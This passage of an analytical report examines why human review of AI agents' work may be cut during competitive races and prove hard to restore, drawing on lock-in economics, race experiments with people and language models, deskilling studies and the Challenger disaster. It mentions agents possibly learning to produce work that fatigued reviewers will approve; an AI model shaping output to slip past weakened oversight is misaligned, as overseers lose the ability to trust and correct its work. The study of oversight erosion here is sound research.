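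Liebowitz and Margolis also make a more general objection about what counts as harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguish three cases. In the first, early events determine the outcome, but nothing better was available. In the second, people made a sensible choice given what they knew, but later regret the outcome. In the third, people knew of an achievable outcome that was better even after all the costs of reaching it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third is clearly a market failure, and that convincing examples of it are very hard to find.

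They also expect people to act when escaping is profitable. In Arthur's model nobody owns either system. If a company owned B, it could pay early adopters to choose it and earn the money back later, but the payment needed rises quickly as A's lead grows. Slightly more than 1 unit persuades a person who prefers B to choose it when A is 6 ahead, but the payment has to exceed 95 when A is 100 ahead.

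David replied in 2001 that this standard excludes most of what makes the subject important. Under uncertainty, people can end up with a bad system even if no one made an avoidable mistake, and the losses are just as real. The standard is also hard to apply in practice, because to prove harm, researchers would have to know how well the losing system would have performed if it had been as widely used and improved as the winner, which they can't observe.

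For human oversight, the objection is persuasive where a company bears the losses from its own errors. If restoring review would be worth more than it costs, the company, or a supplier that sells review tools, can profit by restoring it. If nobody does, it probably isn't worth the cost. The argument is weaker when the errors would harm outsiders. The people who would benefit from review are then not customers of either system, so the owner of the safer system can't recover its payments from them. A harmful outcome could then persist even if people knew about it and could avoid it. It would persist mostly because outsiders share the danger, and increasing returns would only make it more expensive to correct.

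### Review as the slowest step

Better agents also change how much a company gains by removing people. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI companies automate more of their research, the steps still done by people become bottlenecks. They refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

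Suppose a piece of work takes one day, including 0.2 of a day for human review. Removing the review cuts the time to 0.8 of a day, which makes the work 1.25 times as fast. Now suppose agents do everything except the review ten times faster. That part takes 0.08 of a day and the review still takes 0.2, for a total of 0.28. Removing the review would then make the work 3.5 times as fast.

| Speed of the rest of the work | Review's share of total time | Speed-up from removing review |
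|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 2 times faster | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 5 times faster | 56% | 2.25 times |
| 10 times faster | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 50 times faster | 93% | 13.5 times |

Removing review saves 0.2 of a day on each piece of work in every row, but the advantage grows because a company can do more with that time. At the original speed, removing review allows one extra piece of work every four days. When the rest of the work runs ten times faster, it allows almost nine extra pieces a day. A company gains from this only if it has a use for that much more work, and only until something else becomes the slowest step, such as computing power or the time experiments take.

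Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Without any of that waiting, a session would finish five times as fast. But the idle time includes more than waiting for review. A session also waits while a person decides on the next instruction or is at lunch, and one person may have several sessions open at once.

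Parallel work weakens the argument further. If a company can send ten changes to ten reviewers, review delays each change but doesn't limit how many get done in a day, which then depends on how many reviewers the company can pay. Delay matters most when each step depends on the previous result, as in a series of experiments. Pistillo and colleagues expect the pressure to be strongest among the leading AI companies, because those companies believe an early lead in automated research could become permanent.

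A ratchet can be hard to recognise when agents are getting faster, because the same delay then holds up more work. Suppose a company removed review during a race, and its agents had become ten times faster by the time the race ended. Review would now slow the company down far more than it did before the cut. If the company didn't restore review, the earlier cut might not be the reason, since a company that had never cut review might want to do so now.

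### Wider band or moved break-even

When sunk costs are the mechanism behind lock-in, making review cheaper to rebuild makes its loss easier to reverse. In the review team example, sunk costs leave break-even near an annual saving of 100 but put a band from 51 to 183 around it, and cheaper rebuilding narrows that band. If both one-off costs were reduced to 10, for example through a shared pool of trained reviewers and an easy way to reconnect the approval step, the saving would have to fall only to 84, rather than 51, to bring review back.

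Now suppose that unreviewed work has spread among other companies, and that tools, suppliers and customers have adapted to it, adding 60 to what the company saves by doing without reviewers. The company now breaks even when its underlying saving, meaning what it would save without those changes, is 40 rather than 100. When the race ends and the underlying saving returns to 100, the total saving is still 160. For the total to fall to the lower trigger of 51, the underlying saving would have to be −9. Review would then have to save the company wages and time, which is unlikely.

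Cheaper rebuilding helps little here. Even with both one-off costs at 10, the company wouldn't restore review until the underlying saving fell to 24. It would do so much sooner if other companies restored their approval steps too, since the extra 60 exists only because they removed them.

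## Experiments with repeated AI races

In the models so far, firms work out which choice earns the most, or copy whoever earns more. Experiments can show how people behave when they face similar choices for small sums of money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (2026), reports an experiment in which people took part in a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled.

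### People in a two-company race

Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random to play rival companies in a race. In every round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. Players could see their rival's last move, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. An unsafe move also earned more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, worth £2, and tied players split it.

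The winner, or each player in a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, while a loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

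Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. Participants chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their play either. After these results didn't fit their model, Domingos and Han added a version with a maximum risk of 10%. Participants chose the unsafe move somewhat more often in that version, 64% of the time. However, the researchers ran the three versions at different times, and 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in unsafe play isn't statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

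Surprisingly, a 90% risk deterred people no more than a 60% risk. By Domingos and Han's formulas, two players who are always unsafe can expect a payoff of about 27 each at a maximum risk of 60% and only 7 at 90%, compared with 59 for a safe pair. But a player who stays safe against a rival who is always unsafe can expect only 5.4, so anyone who expected an unsafe rival had little reason to be safe at either risk level.

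The other findings are exploratory, meaning that Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing the data. They come from a regression on 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, with a coefficient of 0.607 on the log-odds scale. The odds of an unsafe choice were therefore *e*^0.607, or about 1.8, times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%.

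The effect of falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. But for players who had just played unsafe themselves, the coefficients imply that being behind lowered the odds by about a sixth. This may be partly because people who often play unsafe get ahead by doing so.

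An unsafe choice in the first round raised the odds of later unsafe choices by about 24%, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Domingos and Han's preplanned regression gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient for the rival's last move then drops to 0.28, or odds of 1.3 to 1, and narrowly misses significance. Players who had just chosen unsafe were also less likely to do so again. Some of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both players were unsafe throughout, without reacting to each other. They warn that their coefficients are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round's move on the next.

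### Why early unsafe play is not yet a ratchet

Players could return to safe play whenever they liked, so their first choices didn't act as a ratchet, even though they predicted later ones. A safe move cost the same in the ninth round as in the first, regardless of earlier unsafe moves. Returning to safe play also reduced the risk players had built up. When the maximum risk was 60%, a player who made four unsafe moves and then five safe ones lowered the risk of a setback from 60% to 27%. The unsafe moves still left the player with a lead.

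Participants' first choices may not have caused their later ones, since cautious people probably start cautiously and stay that way. The experiment also kept competitive pressure constant, so it did not test whether people who become less cautious under pressure become cautious again when it eases.

Several other features of real AI races are missing. The setback threatened only the winner, whereas in many of the race models a disaster harms everyone. This changes the best strategy. When Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies at a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and never faces the setback. Coming second would not protect a player from a disaster that harms everyone. The participants were also individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5, with no staff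 to dismiss and no skills that would fade if they stopped being careful.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models, most of them small and low-cost, play the same two-player race against themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

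The table shows the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five models with published figures. Each model's figures come from only ten races each, and the figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
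| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded most, making almost only unsafe moves at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. The models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted all players' first five rounds into eleven typical patterns. People appeared in all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. So a model whose average is close to the human average, such as GPT-5.4-nano, may still play quite differently from people.

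Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two smallest OpenAI models. Unsafe play was 16%, 27% and 22% for GPT-5-nano, and 84%, 87% and 84% for GPT-5.4-nano, so it didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals. But these races can't isolate the effect of more competition, because the companies share a fixed benefit of 4 per round, so adding companies also reduces what each one earns when all play safe. With three companies, each earns 0.33 a round, while with five, each loses 0.2.

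The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a different, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Presenting the same game as a different story changed its rate of unsafe play from zero to as much as a third. All these results are exploratory and a poor guide to what human managers would do.

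### Cooperation in simpler repeated games

Economists have much more evidence on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, survey experiments in which each round has a known chance of being followed by another, which serves as the discount factor. In the 2016 working version, they pool 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 studies, in which participants played many games, usually with new partners. The table shows their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game, for one set of payoffs.

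| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Players respond strongly to how long a game is likely to continue once they have experience, but hardly at all before then. Domingos and Han's participants ran the race only once, so they may not have learned which choices were rewarded. Companies gain experience by competing with each other, but they rarely complete fifteen races.

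In these experiments, people often failed to cooperate even where the folk theorem allows it. One likely reason is that they had to worry about what would happen if they cooperated and the other player didn't. To measure this, set the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection at 1. Let *g* be the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, and *l* the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. A grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least

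*g*/(1 + *g*).

For cooperation to be the better choice even when the other player is as likely to defect from the start as to use a grim trigger, δ must be at least

(*g* + *l*)/(1 + *g* + *l*).

Between these two values, Dal Bó and Fréchette find about as little cooperation as in games with a single round. Cooperation still varies above the higher value. At δ = 0.875, about 86% of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game when *g* and *l* were both one third, but only about 30% did when *l* was 3.5.

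For the two firms that choose between oversight levels of 0.8 and 0.4 each month, *g* = *l* = 1, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 0.67. Their δ of 0.9 is well above both, and in an experiment with the same relative payoffs about 70% of players cooperated. If cuts take six months to detect, δ is replaced by δ^*L*, which is 0.53. High oversight is still an equilibrium, as calculated earlier, but a firm would have to be about 88% sure that its rival will cooperate to choose it. If managers behave like the participants in these experiments, the two firms would need to detect a cut within about three months, even though six is enough in theory.

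### Noisy information and slow returns

Rivals can also misread each other. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's move. The other player saw only the resulting move and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78% of the time when no moves were reversed, 82% when one in sixteen was, and 59% when one in eight was.

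Cooperation survived small amounts of noise because people became more lenient. Across the noisy games in which cooperation was an equilibrium, they cooperated 63–77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in games without noise. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that people used more lenient strategies to sustain cooperation under noisy monitoring. However, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that earnings fell as the shared signal became less accurate.

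In the earlier example with false alarms, both firms punished every alarm. Real companies may ignore the first few, which would avoid some needless cuts in oversight but also give a cheater more time. In an experiment by Toyama and co-authors (2016), where each player received a private signal about the other, people retaliated less when the signals were less accurate. Poor information about rivals' oversight might therefore weaken the threat of retaliation that is supposed to keep oversight high.

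People were slow to restore cooperation once it had broken down. In the noisy games, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's players returned to cooperating in only 18–33% of the rounds that immediately followed a breakdown, although returning required no special payment. Slow recovery alone is weak evidence of lost capacity, because mistrust can also cause it.

### Adding a cost of return

Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments add features such as monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. To test for a ratchet, an experiment would also need to make returning to safe play costly and then remove the pressure to race.

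Suppose the race ends after a few rounds, removing the prize and the setback, but the pair keeps playing. A safe move now earns 2 a round and an unsafe move earns 1, whatever the rival does. A player whose last move was unsafe must pay a one-off cost *k* to play safe again. If each round has a 20% chance of being the last, a player can expect five rounds, counting the current one, so returning to safe play earns an average of 5 more than staying unsafe, before subtracting *k*. Players who care only about their earnings will return to safe play if *k* is 2 but not if it is 8.

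Some pairs should play with *k* = 0. If they also stay unsafe, the cause is habit or mistrust rather than the cost. Other pairs should skip the race and play only the later rounds, to show how often people play safe without having raced. The computer could also choose the first few moves of the race at random, so that any lasting effect of an unsafe start couldn't be due to the kind of person who chooses one.

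Players should know about the cost from the start, as a company knows that restoring human review will mean rehiring. Some may then avoid unsafe moves altogether, just as sunk costs can stop a company from dismissing its reviewers. The experiment would have to count both the players who never make unsafe moves and those who switch to them and don't switch back.

To imitate a loss of skill, *k* could start at zero and rise by 1 with every unsafe move. Returning would then be worthwhile after four unsafe moves but not after six, so a short race would do no lasting harm, but a longer one would.

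## Measured loss and recovery of checking skill

In an experiment, the researcher decides what a player must give up to become careful again. Real reviewers who have relied on AI for a long time need, among other things, practice before they can check work well again. To estimate how much practice, a study would have to measure both whether people's ability to check work without AI declined and whether it recovered once the AI was gone. Most studies so far have tested only for the decline.

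### Colonoscopies without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and counted only the procedures done without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

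The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned the doctors to work with or without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible causes, including the season, a change in the mix of patients and existing trends. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The researchers also reported a larger fall at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could be because good doctors have more skill to lose, or because some centres happened to have an unusually good three months before the AI came.

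Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Gan and Gan point out that the study can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less carefully without one, and could probably drop that habit much faster than relearn what an adenoma looks like.

Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, so their data can't show recovery. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics did before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across (a polyp is a growth, not always an adenoma).

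| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI phase than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary and may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is possible, but their trial doesn't show it. They didn't measure unaided work during the AI phase, so the doctors may have had no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it little.

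The result also does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a drop from 28% to about 23%. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to miss.

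If the experienced doctors did lose skill and regain it, they did so fairly quickly. They averaged about 174 procedures each in the last phase, and their results over the whole phase were close to where they had started. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI held steady after a clinic introduced AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons.

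### Learning a new skill with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI hinders people from acquiring a skill in the first place. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

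The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the group without AI, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which most resemble a reviewer's work. The people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

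Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
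| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the other twelve averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The study randomised only who had access to AI. Participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning.

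The experiment measured learning over about an hour and did not test the participants again later, and they had no job that depended on knowing Trio. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested 55 computing students immediately and again after 48 hours. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it, both immediately (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed over the two days, so in terms of the capacity models, AI seems to have slowed the growth of skill without speeding up its decay. However, the paper cites an earlier study of people learning Python in which AI help had no significant effect on what they remembered, either immediately or a week later.

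Two other experiments from 2026 tested people after taking away the AI they had been using. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 349 people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and 318 without one, then everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used AI did worse and gave up more easily. They more likely put in less effort than lost the skill, since a few minutes with an assistant can hardly make an adult forget fractions. Their effort might recover quickly.

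The second experiment used logic puzzles. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But weaker solvers may be more likely to ask for help, so this comparison alone can't show that AI made anyone worse at solving the puzzles.

### Pilots and reactor operators

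Airlines have used automation for much longer. Gan and Gan summarise simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Research on other skills has similarly found that, without practice, people lose skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faster than at physical ones. Reviewing an agent's work is almost entirely cognitive, so skill at it may also fade faster than physical skill.

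Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. If the relationship is causal, experienced reviewers who stop reviewing can't rely on their past experience to maintain the skill, but they may regain it by starting again. However, the study compared different pilots and didn't follow any through a break and a return to flying.

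Some regulators therefore require practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in a type of aircraft in the past 90 days to fly it. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming the job.

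The 40 hours is the closest these rules come to an estimate of how long it takes to restore a lapsed skill, but it is a regulator's judgement, not a measurement. It also applies to people who have stayed in training, since every licensed operator must pass an operating test each year and practise handling abnormal events. A software reviewer who had not reviewed anything for two years might need much longer. Gan and Gan found no evidence that isolates how long effective training takes to restore independent checking.

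Rules that call for practice also need someone to check that it happens. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had limited ability to determine how often pilots were doing so.

### Skills and the organisations that keep them

The missing figure for relearning time may matter less than whether the reviewers are still on staff. Suppose forty reviewers have kept their jobs but are out of practice, and each needs 40 hours of supervised work. Retraining them would take 1,600 hours, or about ten months of one person's working time, plus the supervisors' time. For most companies, this would cost little compared with replacing all forty.

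But the reactor rule depends on having an active operator to supervise a returning one. If all forty reviewers lapsed together, nobody would be left to supervise. Such a shortage could produce the tipping point in Battu's model. An organisation can therefore struggle to recover even if each member could relearn the work quickly with a good teacher.

Counting staff can hide this problem. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%. The average area chair's load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. A company might similarly find it easier to add people who can approve a change than people who can settle a disagreement about one.

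If Shen and Tamkin's result holds over years, a company could keep hiring beginners and get more code from them with AI, but still end up with fewer people able to find faults in it. Restoring review would then take as long as training a new generation of reviewers. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test this.

The studies also don't measure institutional memory, such as knowing why a system has an odd-looking safeguard that nobody should remove. The doctors in Poland and Norway kept their jobs and continued doing colonoscopies, so the studies can't show what happens when a company dismisses its experts or gives their work to an AI agent.

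### Whether overseeing AI wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can follow, and keeps asking for approval. The person gets tired and starts to approve by rule of thumb, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The person also does less of the underlying work, and so becomes worse at judging it. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that a tired person will accept, which would weaken oversight further.

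The evidence for these steps is uneven. Shen and Tamkin provide good evidence that using AI can impair short-term learning, and the colonoscopy and pilot studies make it plausible that established skills weaken without practice. But the people in these studies were doing the work themselves, with help, rather than overseeing an agent, so the studies don't show that supervising causes the damage. The claim about fatigue rests largely on developers' own accounts and older research into automation. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a potential risk but do not measure it.

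Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This gives reason to doubt that adaptation will be easy, but it doesn't show that the losses are permanent. Fatigue should pass with rest or a change of task, whereas a lost skill needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both, including breaks, rotation and regular work without AI.

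Another of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, which could answer both questions about skill directly. A company would test its reviewers without AI before it introduced the agents, again after months of use, and several times after the reviewers had gone back to working unaided. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 75% to 65%, it would need about 325 planted errors in each period, or about eight for each of forty reviewers, if the results were independent of one another. The company would have to count reviewers who left as lost capacity, because otherwise the average could recover just from the weakest leaving.

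## Case studies of slipping safety norms

Reviewers who can still find errors may stop looking for them because everyone around them has come to see less checking as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle had a fault that NASA's engineers had known about for years, and all seven people on board died.

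### Damage that became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle. Each was made of steel segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept the hot gas inside. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Thiokol responded when it did.

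| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Thiokol suspected holes in the insulating putty. Managers didn't report the damage at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion at two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory |
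| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 | NASA concluded that a leak test at too low a pressure had missed a bad seal, and relied on a higher pressure from then on |

The 1984 calculation left a margin of only about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the supposed maximum, because the calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded with a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flights until engineers had solved the problem or could show that it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that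 if the analysis had failed for one type of joint, he should have doubted it for the other.

NASA also kept relying on the backup ring after its own engineers had shown it might not work. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as one where the failure of a single seal could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup for such parts, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Several managers still believed the backup would nearly always work, and in 1985 Thiokol justified accepting damage to the first ring partly by counting on the second.

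The leak test probably made the damage more common, because the air blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers knew about this link, but a problem with a known cause can seem under control even while it gets worse.

A commission member suggested to Mulloy that the limit for acceptable damage had risen along with the damage, and Mulloy agreed. Reviewers had judged new damage mainly against what earlier reviews had accepted, and had stopped comparing it with the original expectation of no damage.

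### Mistake or misconduct

The commission called the launch decision flawed and found that those who made it didn't know the joint's recent history or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. Vaughan looked further back and concluded that most of the people involved had sincerely come to believe the joint was safe. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she writes in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes.

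In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why people came to take the warnings less seriously. An undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They treated the most unusual damage as a freak event, and recurring damage as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Senior officials depended on the project teams for their information, and NASA's safety office depended for its money on the organisation it was supposed to check. Having followed the procedures also reassured staff.

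Normalization of deviance differs from knowing rule-breaking. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule still recognises it and may hide the violation, whereas NASA's engineers recorded the damage and discussed it in formal reviews. Punishing violators does little good if they believe they are complying. Vaughan also notes that NASA stopped flights to repair other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, which suggests that its managers had not simply stopped caring about safety.

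Her account fits the organisation as a whole better than it fits some of the people in it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but said he had not told "the right people". Some staff also did not follow procedure. NASA's rules required them to report launch constraints to more senior officials, who apparently never learned of this one.

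### Baselines and boundaries

In a 1995 paper, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar loss of the original standard, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists tended to take the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and to measure decline from there. Stocks were smaller by the time the next generation started work, so the standard fell without anyone changing their mind. In a company with high staff turnover, a "generation" of reviewers might last only two or three years.

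In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen suggests why safety practices slip. He describes people at work as operating within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push them away from bankruptcy, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from an unbearable workload. Both pressures tend to move them toward unsafe performance, which is usually the hardest boundary to see.

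More layers of protection don't necessarily help, because breaching one has no visible effect as long as the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, after the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each economized without seeing where the others had. Similarly, a software team might stop reading an agent's changes because it expects automated tests to catch the faults, while the testing team drops some tests because it assumes people read the changes.

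*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that the account is coherent, but it does not measure how often real organisations behave this way.

Rasmussen argues that a safety campaign works only as long as it keeps pushing against the pressures he describes, which implies that practice might recover if those pressures eased. Pauly's mechanism could make the drift last even then, because once nobody remembers the old level of oversight, no one will have a reason to return to it when a race ends.

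### What a clean record teaches

Suppose a company cuts review by 5% of its previous level in each round. After ten rounds, 0.95¹⁰ or about 60% of the original review remains, although no single cut looked large. A rule that limited each cut to 5% would have allowed all ten, but a rule that review must never fall below 90% of its original level would have blocked the third.

If working with less review carries a 2% risk of a serious accident in each round, a firm has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of completing twenty rounds without one. About two in three such firms will therefore have a clean record and may conclude that cutting review was safe. If other firms copy the ones that did well, as in the race model of Han and colleagues, reduced review will spread.

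The firms should have learned little from their clean record. A firm that starts out thinking a 2% risk per round and a 0.2% risk equally likely should still put a 41% probability on the 2% risk after twenty clean rounds. Ruling out a 2% risk with 95% confidence would take 149 clean rounds. NASA completed 24 shuttle flights before it lost Challenger, but a shuttle with a 3% chance of disaster on each flight would get through 24 flights about half the time.

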